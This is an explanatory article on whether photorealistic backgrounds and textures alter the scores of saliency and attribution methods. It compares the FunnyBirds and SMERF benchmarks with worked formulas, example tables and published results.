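# Simple or photorealistic test images: do realistic backgrounds and textures change the results of explanation benchmarks?

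## How generated images are used to test explanations of image classifiers

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that uses the pixels of an image to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "husky" or "wolf". It learns from labelled examples. Nobody specifies which features it should use, and people can't tell which ones it uses by reading the millions of numbers inside the trained network. An explanation method is meant to identify which parts or properties of an input a classifier relied on. Researchers often test these methods on computer-generated images because the maker of an image knows what in it determines the label.

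Researchers disagree about how realistic these images need to be. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth tried adding photographic backgrounds and textured body parts to their rendered birds, found their measurements largely unaffected, and kept the plain version. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) replaced the black backgrounds in their test with natural ones and got generally worse results.

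### What a classifier puts out, and what a label leaves open

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function can turn logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Explanations usually concern the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*: the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the logit for "cat" has fallen, while the logit for "dog" concerns only dogs. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), a comparison of fifteen methods on photographs, also explains the logit of the correct class.

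Most explanation methods produce an attribution map, which gives every pixel a number for its importance to the classifier's output. Checking a map requires knowing which pixels really were important, and a labelled photograph does not contain that information. For example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. A correct map for this classifier would highlight the snow, but scoring maps against the animal's outline would favour an incorrect map that highlights the wolf's face.

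Explanation methods are commonly scored on whether they highlight the labelled object. In the "pointing game", a method scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel falls on that object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, in which case the test penalises an explanation for correctly highlighting the road. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish faults in the explanation method from faults in the classifier or artefacts of the altered test images.

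### The methods in brief

The gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues takes the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the logit changes as the pixel changes. Input×Gradient multiplies this derivative by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

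Both can miss a feature once the classifier's response to it has levelled off. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x made the whole difference. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, typically all black, to the actual image x. Pixel i receives

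(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the classifier's output. The values for all pixels sum to F(x) − F(x′). The factor in front has a side effect that matters for test images: a pixel of the same colour as the baseline gets exactly zero, whatever the classifier does with it. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates this on photographs, where the black-baseline version fails to highlight black pixels. On a test image with a black background, then, the method cannot wrongly mark the background at all. On a photographic background it can.

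*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in some networks, which is enlarged to the size of the image.

Other methods only need to run the classifier on altered copies of the image. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, divides the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. The weights of that model are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. It assigns each feature the average change in output from adding that feature, taken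 over all orders in which the features could be added. One version of SHAP uses LIME's regression but weights the samples differently. RISE multiplies the image by many random masks and gives each pixel the average classifier score of the masked images in which it stayed visible.

These methods can disagree even when each works as intended. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. For inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

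A counterfactual image is a different kind of explanation, an edited copy of the input that is meant to show the minimal change that would flip the prediction (*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, 2026). Recent methods mostly use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. According to *FiRe* (2026), the first of these methods, DiME, used the classifier's gradients to steer the noise removal towards the other class. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines the edits to regions that matter for the decision.

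### From flat shapes to generated photographs

The simplest test images are flat drawings. Kim and colleagues use black images of 64 by 64 pixels that may contain a white letter A or B, a large white box and a smaller one. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives twelve combinations. Whoever creates the dataset chooses the label for each combination. If only images with both boxes are labelled positive, the letter is irrelevant to the label by construction.

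Plain 3D renders add depth, shading and overlap. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a test set of 10,000 images, each showing three to ten coloured solids on the same grey surface. They derive a pixel-exact mask for any object from the full scene description that the rendering software saves. Their network answers questions about the image, so different objects matter in the same image depending on the question. In this dispute, "simple rendered images" means both flat drawings and plain renders.

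A composite image is an object or shape pasted onto a separate background. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) place filled or empty circles, squares and triangles over crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The maker of a composite chooses the object, its position and which backgrounds go with which class, but does not control what each background contains. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) review another dataset, in which objects cut from photographs are pasted onto photographed scenes. Each image has one label for the object and one for the scene, and the correct explanation depends on which of the two the classifier learned.

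Physically based rendering simulates how light falls on materials, so that shadows, reflections and surface textures are consistent with each other. It still works from a scene description, which gives control over every object, but somebody has to model the surroundings in detail. Generative models produce a photographic look with far less work but offer much less control, because the user supplies only a text prompt and perhaps a region to fill in. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, used one such model, Stable Diffusion, to repaint parts of photographs. They had to leave out classes that the model could not draw reliably, and they never repainted more than half an image, because beyond that the model often just added another object. Images from either technique count as photorealistic if they have natural textures,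 lighting and surroundings and are meant to pass for photographs.

"Realistic" covers several properties that can vary separately. The background may be plain or cluttered, and the object's surface may be smooth or textured. The background may also be statistically linked to the label, and a classifier can exploit this background correlation. The *Waldo* composites have very busy backgrounds but no such correlation, since every class draws on the same pool of pages. Their backgrounds are pure distractors, meaning visible elements that carry no information about the label. Kim and colleagues can instead make two white boxes on black predict the label perfectly while the letter predicts nothing. Photographs usually combine clutter, texture and correlation. For example, Domeniconi and colleagues note that some bird species in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, may appear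 only against particular backgrounds such as trees. If a method does worse on photographs than on plain renders, any of these properties could be responsible, and an experiment that changes all of them at once cannot show which.

### Two sources of ground truth

In this field, ground truth means what an explanation should show. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The first comes from the rule used to generate the data, so if only the shape determines the label, the explanation should mark the shape. The second comes from the trained classifier and includes anything that affects its output, whether or not the classifier should rely on it.

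The data rule is easy to read off, but *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that trained models are imperfect and may not follow it, so researchers also check the classifier itself. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that their classifiers reach around 99% accuracy on images whose backgrounds cannot predict the class, and infer that the classifiers base their decisions on the shape. This is good evidence that the classifiers use the shape, but weaker evidence that the background has no influence on the logit, since an input unrelated to the label can still help a classifier subtract noise (a suppressor variable). Kim and colleagues check more directly by testing the classifier on new images from every combination of letter and boxes, including pairs of combinations that differ in a single element, to see whether its answers follow the intended rule.

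An intervention, a controlled change to one element of an image, gets at the classifier itself. For a part Sⱼ of image x, its importance is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x∖Sⱼ)

where f is the classifier's output and x∖Sⱼ is the image with that part removed. If taking away a bird's beak lowers the logit for its species from 9 to 5, the beak's importance is 4. The formula treats parts one at a time, and this is a real simplification. Suppose that beak and tail are each sufficient for recognition. Removing either alone changes nothing, and both come out as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues say openly that their single-part test assumes a simplified model which processes each part separately.

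### Why blanking out pixels misleads

Removing an object from a photograph normally means covering it with black, grey or a blur. Classifiers rarely see such images in training, so it is hard to separate the effect of the patch from the effect of losing the object. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and a standard convolutional network classified the result as a crossword puzzle. Across many photographs, blacking out random areas shifted the predictions towards mazes, crosswords and cartons. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, most predictions had nothing to do with the original.

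Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME had ranked highest for this network, and the predictions flipped about as fast as when they removed random regions. The test therefore no longer showed whether LIME's ranking was better than a random one. Cohen and colleagues report the same problem with several kinds of deletion and blurring.

For photographs, there are ways around the problems caused by removing parts of an image. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, can skip the removed patches, and convolutional networks handle missing regions better after training on partly blacked-out images. Cohen and colleagues use a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. When a matching source image exists, as it does for manipulated photographs, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) recommends filling the gap with pixels from that image.

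The maker of a rendered image of a bird can render the scene again without the beak, and the new image correctly shows whatever was behind it. But a bird without a beak is still unlike the classifier's training images if they show only complete birds, so Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training set.

Blanking out part of an image can also happen to be harmless if the background is plain. Painting a white box black in one of the images by Kim and colleagues gives exactly the image they would have drawn without the box, whereas painting over an object on a photographic background leaves a black patch. LIME and RISE compute their maps using this kind of masking, so changing the background can alter their results even if the classifier still uses the same features.

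### Score, ranking and verdict

A claim about whether realism "changes the results" can refer to a method's score, the ranking of methods, or whether a method passes a set threshold. For example, suppose the pass mark is 0.5, and method A scores 0.80 and method B 0.65 on plain images, but A scores 0.60 and B 0.45 on photorealistic ones. Both scores fall by 0.20 and B no longer passes, but A still ranks above B.

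Kim and colleagues divide the area the map and the ground truth share by the area the two cover together, and call a method correct if the result exceeds 0.5. They also report each method's worst case, because a method with a decent average can still fail badly on some tasks.

The ranking of explanation methods can depend on the test used, even when the images stay the same. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues on convolutional networks, tests based on deletion, blurring and mean-colour replacement all ranked SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, first. Their own test, which repaints regions with a generative model, favoured Grad-CAM or a related method called FullGrad. Metrics are also sensitive to different changes in an explanation. Domeniconi and colleagues discuss ROAD, a metric that depends only on the order of the pixels by importance. If a busier background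 raised the importance values of all background pixels without changing that order, the ROAD score would stay the same, while the score from a metric that compares the values themselves with the ground truth would fall.

The two findings at the start of this section may therefore be compatible. If every score drops modestly but the ranking of methods stays the same, someone comparing methods could call the results "largely unaffected", while someone deciding whether any method is good enough to use could call them "generally worse".

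## The case for simple images: the FunnyBirds experiments

Hesse and colleagues compare their method to controlled laboratory research, where controlling every variable rules out irrelevant influences and makes the evidence clearer. Photographic backgrounds weaken that control because they contain grass, shadows and branches that nobody chose individually, any of which could explain a bad score. Hesse and colleagues also cite Flying Chairs and MPI Sintel as precedents. These artificial datasets for programs that estimate motion between video frames advanced their field without being fully realistic.

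The other half of the argument is about cost. Suppose an image consists of an object o and a background b, and the classifier has learned to ignore b. Its output f(o, b) is then the same for every background, and so is the effect of removing part j,

f(o, b) − f(o∖j, b)

whether the bird stands in a meadow or on a grey floor. The ground truth from interventions stays the same, so modelling the meadow takes extra work and adds no information about which parts matter.

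This reasoning applies to the ground truth but not to the explanations. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in single pixels, and a network can be sensitive to such changes in the background even if its output is nearly the same for every natural background. LIME's superpixels also change with the background, even if the classifier's output doesn't. Only an experiment can show whether the scores of explanation methods also stay the same.

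### The grey floor of CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues had already chosen a plain background in 2020, mainly to avoid background correlations. They note that image classifiers can fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or report a herd of sheep on an empty green hillside. The grey surface in CLEVR-XAI is the same in every image and can't help predict any answer, so they conclude that the relevant information must be on the objects.

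This allows two scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the attribution inside the ground-truth mask divided by the total attribution in the image, so a map with 80 of its 100 units on the correct sphere scores 0.8. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-valued pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Arras and colleagues use masks of the objects that a question is about and, as a weaker check, a mask of all objects in the scene. A method that scores badly even on the weaker check has assigned importance to the bare floor.

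Even on a bare floor, a network might recognise an object's shape from the empty space around it. Arras and colleagues reduced this problem by often placing objects close together or partly behind one another. A uniform background rules out background correlation, but the pixels just outside an object can still be legitimately relevant.

The ground truth in CLEVR-XAI comes from the rule that generates each question and its answer. Hesse and colleagues wanted to measure what the trained network itself relies on, so they needed images they could remove things from.

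### Fifty species from 26 parts

FunnyBirds is modeled on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs popular in research on explanations. Each artificial bird has a neutral body and five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Hesse and colleagues chose parts that have a single-word name and attach directly to the body, so that removing one never leaves another floating. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which can form 2,592 different birds. They picked 50 of these at random as the classes.

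The rendering software uses toon shading, which gives surfaces the flat look of a cartoon, and a light source that casts shadows. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary at random. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

These images are plain, but they include background objects as distractors. Hesse and colleagues checked that these objects don't indicate the species. Classification was no better than random guessing on images without any bird parts.

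FunnyBirds removes zero to five parts at random from half of the training images so that the networks become familiar with missing parts. A bird with only its beak and tail left may fit several species, so its training target is split equally among all species with that beak and tail.

### Three formulas and one bird

Explanations come in different forms, so Hesse and colleagues first translate each one into statements about parts. For an attribution map, the importance of a part is the sum of the pixel values inside it. This sum can be negative. *FunnyBirds Framework*, the software guide (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), gives an example with −1.25 for the beak and 0.32 for the tail. A part counts as "important" if it receives more than t per cent of the map's total. The software tries 80 values of t and keeps the one that best balances finding the relevant parts and leaving out the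 irrelevant ones.

In this invented example, a bird stands among three background objects and its species has a logit of 10. The table lists the logit after removing each element, the drop in the logit, and the element's share of an attribution map, which is also invented.

| Element | Logit without it | Drop | Share of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6.0 | 4.0 | 30% |
| Wings | 7.0 | 3.0 | 20% |
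| Tail | 8.0 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Feet | 9.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Eyes | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Background object 1 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 6% |
| Background object 2 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Background object 3 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 2% |

Single deletion tests whether the explanation puts the five bird parts in the right order:

SD = ½ + (1/2N) Σₙ ρ(PI(xₙ), Δ(xₙ))

Here N is the number of test images, PI(xₙ) holds the five importance scores from the explanation of image xₙ, and Δ(xₙ) holds the five drops in the logit. The Spearman rank correlation ρ is 1 if both put the parts in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. In the example, the map swaps wings with tail and feet with eyes, so four parts are each one place off. That gives ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8 and a single-deletion score of 0.9. An explanation that orders the parts at random would average 0.5.

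Distractibility measures how well an explanation leaves out what doesn't matter:

D = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |P(xₙ) ∩ U(xₙ)| / |U(xₙ)|

P(xₙ) is the set of elements that the explanation marks as important. U(xₙ) is the set of elements, including background objects, whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. For the example bird, 5% of the logit is 0.5, so U contains the eyes and all three background objects. With t at 4%, the map marks two of these four as important, the eyes and the first background object, so D is 0.5.

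Background independence is a property of the classifier alone. It is the share of background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%:

BI = (1/NB) Σₙ Σ_b [f(xₙ) − f(xₙ∖b) < 0.05 |f(xₙ)|]

B is the average number of background objects per image, and the inner sum runs over the background objects b in image xₙ. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example bird gets a perfect 1 because each of its background objects lowers the logit by only 0.4.

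A perfect score therefore allows the background more influence than one might expect. If the three effects add up, the background objects together contribute 1.2 to the logit, more than the feet do. The condition also concerns only drops, so if removing an object raised the logit from 10 to 13, the object would still count as irrelevant.

### Scores on the plain birds

The full benchmark has three more checks on the parts that an explanation marks as important. These parts should include enough to identify the species, the prediction should stay the same when only they remain, and it should change when they are removed. The completeness score is the average of distractibility and the mean of these three checks. The single deletion score is used for correctness. Contrastivity tests whether explanations for two different species each highlight that species' own parts. The mean score is the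 average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. These are the mean scores of five methods on two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
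| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The ranking of explanation methods depends on the network, even though the images are the same. Grad-CAM comes first on VGG16 and fourth on the transformer. BagNet had the highest mean score, 0.90. It classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, which makes it unusually easy to explain with a map. LIME's mean of about 0.3 is misleadingly low because it includes zeros for correctness and contrastivity. Hesse and colleagues enter these zeros because LIME marks pixels as important or unimportant without grading them. Its completeness is between 0.86 and 0.91.

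Every method was weak on correctness. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients has a single-deletion score of 0.59, equivalent to a rank correlation of only 0.18, and Input×Gradient is close to chance at 0.54. The best score in the table is 0.79, for RISE on the transformer. These results support the use of simple images, because a test that every method passed easily would be of little use.

Full control over the scene also made it possible to check which bird parts an explanation touches, which in photographs would require someone to outline every beak and wing by hand. ProtoPNet is a network whose explanations match patches of the test image to patches of training images, called prototypes. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 such matches and found that both patches touched the same type of part, such as a wing, in only 510. Of the test patches, 26.3% touched no part of the bird.

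### The trial with photographic backgrounds

Hesse and colleagues describe their trial of real background images and textured parts in only three sentences. They left both out for simplicity because, "with neural models learning to ignore these 'distractions', our quantitative analysis was largely unaffected".

Hesse and colleagues give no figures for the trial in the paper or its supplement. They also don't specify which networks and explanation methods they tried, how many background photographs they used, or which scores they compared. The project page for their code has the rendering scripts, the evaluation code and, since March 2025, additional explanation methods, but no mention of a realistic version of the birds.

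A later paper by the same researchers, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), allows an indirect comparison because it applies single deletion to ImageNet photographs. They divide each photograph into 16 square patches, overwrite one patch at a time with a uniform colour, and compare the drop in the logit with the attribution inside that patch. Before the test, they train the network further on images, half of which have one patch missing, for the same reason that they included incomplete birds in FunnyBirds.

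Hesse and colleagues list scores for 19 methods on a ResNet-50, using both photographs and FunnyBirds images, and the two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.67. On photographs alone, the rank correlation is 0.90 when the number of patches goes from 16 to 64, and at least 0.996 when the training is repeated with a different random seed. Switching from birds to photographs therefore reorders the methods more than either of those changes. For example, Integrated Gradients scores higher with a black baseline than with a random-noise baseline on the birds (0.587 against 0.562), but lower on the photographs (0.196 against 0.255). They take this as a sign that the best baseline depends on the dataset.

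This can't all be attributed to realism, because the test on photographs also uses different classes and a differently trained network, and it removes squares instead of body parts. Many of the bird scores are also too close together to rank reliably. For example, five variants of Grad-CAM score between 0.554 and 0.559.

The comparison doesn't show lower scores on photographs either. The bird scores are ρ rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Converted back, Grad-CAM's correlation is 0.11 on the birds, against 0.24 on the photographs, possibly because some of the 16 squares contain only background, and telling those from the object may be easier than ranking five parts of a bird.

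### What "largely unaffected" could hide

Retraining a network changes the scores even if the images stay the same, and the size of this change helps in judging whether other changes are small. Hesse and colleagues trained each of the three networks twice and compared the mean scores of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient between the two runs. The differences ranged from 0.003 to 0.039, with the largest on the transformer. Using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed the mean by at most 0.009.

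On VGG16, Grad-CAM scores 0.86, Integrated Gradients 0.85 and the absolute version of Integrated Gradients 0.83. If photographic backgrounds shifted these means by two or three hundredths in different directions, their order could reverse, and the results could still fairly be called "largely unaffected". Between the two training runs of VGG16, the score differed by 0.005 for Integrated Gradients and by 0.023 for Input×Gradient. Hesse and colleagues didn't repeat the measurement for Grad-CAM, so it's unclear whether its lead of 0.01 would hold in a second training run, even on the original simple images.

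Other results have wider margins. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scores 0.06 higher than its absolute version, while retraining changed the mean score by no more than 0.008. Realistic images would have to change the scores much more than retraining did to reverse that ranking.

The mean score can also hide a change in a single check. Distractibility is the only check that directly involves background objects, and it makes up half of completeness, or a sixth of the mean score. If realistic backgrounds lowered distractibility by 0.2 and changed nothing else, the mean would fall by 0.033, which is within the range of the retraining differences.

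The way the benchmark scores a map matters even more. Single deletion uses only the attribution inside the five bird parts, so highlights in the scenery don't affect it. If the example bird stood in front of a photographed forest that attracted half of the map's total attribution, every share in the table would be halved. The order of the parts would stay the same, and so would the single-deletion score of 0.9. At a threshold of 4%, the feet and the first background object would no longer count as important, but the software searches for the best threshold again and could choose 2%. The map would then mark the same elements as before, and distractibility would still be 0.5.

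The same change would lower the relevance mass accuracy of Arras and colleagues, which is the share of attribution on the bird's parts, from 0.90 to 0.45. Kim and colleagues, who got lower scores on photographic backgrounds, also compare the area of the map with the area of the ground truth. Scores on FunnyBirds could therefore stay stable where scores on their test clearly decline, and both results could be correct.

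Software errors can have larger effects than any of this. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code for ProtoPNet. Correcting it raised the network's single-deletion score from 0.24 to 0.75 and its contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56, which brings the mean score from 0.48 to about 0.69. The original FunnyBirds paper had listed poor correctness among ProtoPNet's weaknesses.

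Opłatek and colleagues also replaced the bounding boxes around ProtoPNet's matches with its more precise similarity maps. The single deletion score rose further to 0.83, while the score on the check that keeps only the important parts fell from 0.91 to 0.84. These findings don't directly concern the other explanation methods or the trial with real backgrounds. But the error was found because the code and the scores were public, which shows why an unpublished comparison is hard to rely on.

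Small differences matter because researchers still use the benchmark to compare methods that score almost the same. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026), Myana, Jha and Wu reported that their variant of Integrated Gradients leads on FunnyBirds by an average of 3.4% in completeness and 2.1% in contrastivity. On the transformer, its completeness is 0.929, against 0.900 for the runner-up. When Hesse and colleagues retrained their transformer, scores on the three checks that make up half of completeness changed by 0.051 to 0.110 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Changes of that size make a lead of 0.029 on one trained network hard to interpret, and a similar shift from realistic scenery would matter. Myana and colleagues also tested their method on photographs, as Hesse and colleagues recommend.

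### Why the networks may have ignored the scenery

Hesse and colleagues' explanation is that networks learn to ignore distractions. The results on the plain birds are good evidence for this, since background independence is 0.99 or 1.00 for every network except B-cos, which aligns its weights with the input to make its decisions easier to explain. B-cos scores 0.87, meaning that removing a background object lowered its logit by 5% or more in about one case in eight. Hesse and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. B-cos was still 96% accurate, so a network can classify these birds well without ignoring everything around them.

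These figures come from removing cartoon objects one at a time. The parts of a photograph behind the bird can't be removed this way, so measuring background independence would mean replacing the whole photograph. Hesse and colleagues report no such measurement.

Two features of the training probably made the scenery easier to ignore. The first is that some training images had parts of the bird removed. Some of these images lack all five parts and fit all 50 species equally well, so the correct output is the same probability for every species. If each number of missing parts is equally likely, about one training image in twelve is of this kind, which gives the networks some 4,000 examples in which the background is unrelated to the species. Ordinary image collections contain no such examples. If the trial with real backgrounds used the same training scheme, its networks had been trained to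 ignore those same backgrounds.

The finding may also be limited to networks pretrained on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues started all their networks from ImageNet weights, so the networks had already learned to find objects in photographs with cluttered surroundings and natural textures. Photographic backgrounds were familiar to them, perhaps more so than the cartoon birds. A network trained from scratch would have to learn from the 50,000 bird images alone which textures belong to the bird and which to the background. It might do this just as well, since the backgrounds are random and give no clue to the bird's class. But Hesse and colleagues report no results for networks without pretraining.

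## The case for realistic backgrounds: the same task on black, noise and photographs

Hesse and colleagues describe their trial with photographic backgrounds in three sentences, while Kim and colleagues describe theirs in full. Their test suite, SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework), places the same letters and boxes on black, random noise or photographs of baseball stadiums. Explanation methods scored lower on noise than on black, and lower still on the photographs.

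The stadiums match the example that motivated the task. A classifier that detects baseball bats may recognise the bat itself, but it may also rely on the hitter and glove that tend to appear with it. In a 2022 conference talk, Kim and colleagues explained that the letter stands for the bat, the small box for the hitter and the large box for the glove.

### Seven rules for twelve groups of images

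The 64-by-64-pixel images fall into twelve groups, one for each combination of letter and boxes (Box 1 and Box 2). A rule assigns a label to each group, and Kim and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of seven rules.

| Rule | What decides the label | Groups with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-FR | Box 1 | 12 |
| Simple-NR | The letter | 8 |
| Complex-FR | Whether both boxes are present | 12 |
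| Complex-CR1 | Box 1 if Box 2 is present, otherwise the letter | 10 |
| Complex-CR2 | Box 2 if Box 1 is present, otherwise the letter | 10 |
| Complex-CR3 | Box 1 if Box 2 is absent, otherwise the letter | 10 |
| Complex-CR4 | Box 2 if Box 1 is absent, otherwise the letter | 10 |

FR, NR and CR stand for full, no and conditional reliance on the boxes, which represent features that a letter detector shouldn't need. The entries for CR1, CR3 and CR4 are inferences from the groups that have no label. Under CR3, for example, an image without a letter has no label if Box 2 is present, so the letter must determine the label when Box 2 is present.

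The correct explanation can differ between groups even under a single rule. Under CR2, it marks both boxes if both are present, only Box 1 if Box 2 is missing, and the letter if Box 1 is missing.

Accuracy in each group also shows whether a classifier has learned the rule or a shortcut. A CR2 classifier that used only the boxes would have to guess on images without Box 1, where the letter determines the class. On black backgrounds, the classifiers' accuracy in every group was 1.00 for the two simple rules and at least 0.90 for the complex rules.

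### The share of attribution on the right object

The main score in SMERF, the attribution focus level, is the share of the total attribution that falls on an object. This is the same ratio as the relevance mass accuracy of Arras and colleagues. Kim and colleagues compute it once for the objects that matter to the label and once for those that don't. The rest of the attribution lies on the background. A method passes if the share on the relevant objects exceeds 0.5.

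Kim and colleagues also report the overlap measure, which keeps only the n highest-valued pixels, where n is the number of pixels in the relevant object. They illustrate its weakness with an invented map in which the pixels of a relevant object A have the value 1, those of an irrelevant object B 0.8, and those of the background 0.001. The overlap is perfect with A and zero with B, because every pixel of A outranks every pixel of B. The shares of attribution, 0.75 for A and 0.24 for B, show that the map highlights both objects.

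Their main comparison of black and photographic backgrounds uses each method's share on its worst group of images.

### Scores on three backgrounds

Kim and colleagues tested fifteen methods, counting variants. They chose the black background to make the objects easy for the classifier to identify, and expected it to improve the explanation methods' scores too.

With black backgrounds and simple rules, most methods reached 0.5 on average but scored lower in their worst cases. Under Simple-FR, almost every method did worst on the images with a letter and both boxes, and several highlighted all three objects although only Box 1 mattered. LRP-Epsilon, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, stayed above 0.5 even on these images. It traces the output back through the network and splits it at each layer according to how much each unit contributed.

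No method reached an average of 0.5 on the complex rules. Under CR2, thirteen of the fifteen methods did worst on images with Box 1 and the letter B. Only Box 1 matters in these images, but most methods gave the letter more attribution. An empty background doesn't guarantee good results, because a method can still give more attribution to the wrong object.

The drop from simple to complex rules also appeared with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. It remained after adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes. This training did, however, help the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on simple rules.

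For the noise test, Kim and colleagues gave every background pixel random colour values between 0 and 150, out of a maximum of 255. The classifiers still reached near-perfect accuracy on all seven rules, but the worst-case scores of the explanation methods fell, even on simple rules.

The photographs come from Places, a large collection of labelled scenes. The new classifiers had an accuracy of 0.99 on both simple rules and between 0.93 and 0.99 on the complex ones. In the worst case, every method scored far below 0.5, even on simple rules. Scores were still lower on complex rules than on simple ones, and the overall drop from the black-background scores was larger than with noise. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower scores to noise from the background. They plot the scores and don't tabulate them, so it's hard to say exactly how much any one method's score fell.

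Accuracy on photographs was 0.93 for both Complex-FR and CR3, down from about 0.99 on black, and Kim and colleagues don't report accuracy for each group. If all groups have the same number of test images, 0.93 on Complex-FR could mean that the classifier gets 84% of one group wrong and everything else right. The classifier would then not be following the rule in that group, so the ground truth there would be wrong. At an accuracy of 0.99, the classifier could get at most 12% of one group wrong for Simple-FR and 8% for Simple-NR. The low explanation scores on the simple rules are therefore stronger evidence that the photographs affected the explanations and not just the classifiers.

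### How small amounts of attribution add up

The objects in these images are tiny compared with the background. Suppose a map gives each of the 100 pixels in a 10-by-10 box a value of 1 and each of the other 3,996 pixels a value of 0.02. The values add up to 100 inside the box and 79.9 outside it, so the box has 56% of the total and the method passes. If the value of each pixel outside the box rises to 0.03, the outside total rises to 119.9, the box's share drops to 45%, and the method fails.

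The failing map still marks the box 33 times as strongly as its surroundings, and most people would call it a good explanation. A uniform map would give the box a share of only 2.4%.

In general, if an object has k of the n pixels in an image, with an average attribution of a per pixel on the object and b elsewhere, its share is

ka / (ka + (n − k)b)

This exceeds 0.5 only if b/a is less than k/(n − k). For a 10-by-10 box the limit is 0.025. An earlier version of the dataset also had a 4-by-4 box, for which the limit is 0.004. The 0.5 pass mark is therefore about six times as strict for the smaller box, whatever the rule.

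A classifier can ignore the background in its decisions and still produce leakage of this kind. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the label, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. The gradient was still nonzero on the patch, and most of the other methods they tested also assigned it noticeable attribution.

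Their explanation is that networks don't filter out irrelevant features on the way to the output. In 100 photographs, they switched off the network's internal responses either to the object or to the background. Switching off the object responses reduced the correct class's lead much more. But the network's layers appeared to pass on both kinds of response about equally often, and small gradients on the background grew as they travelled back through the layers to the pixels.

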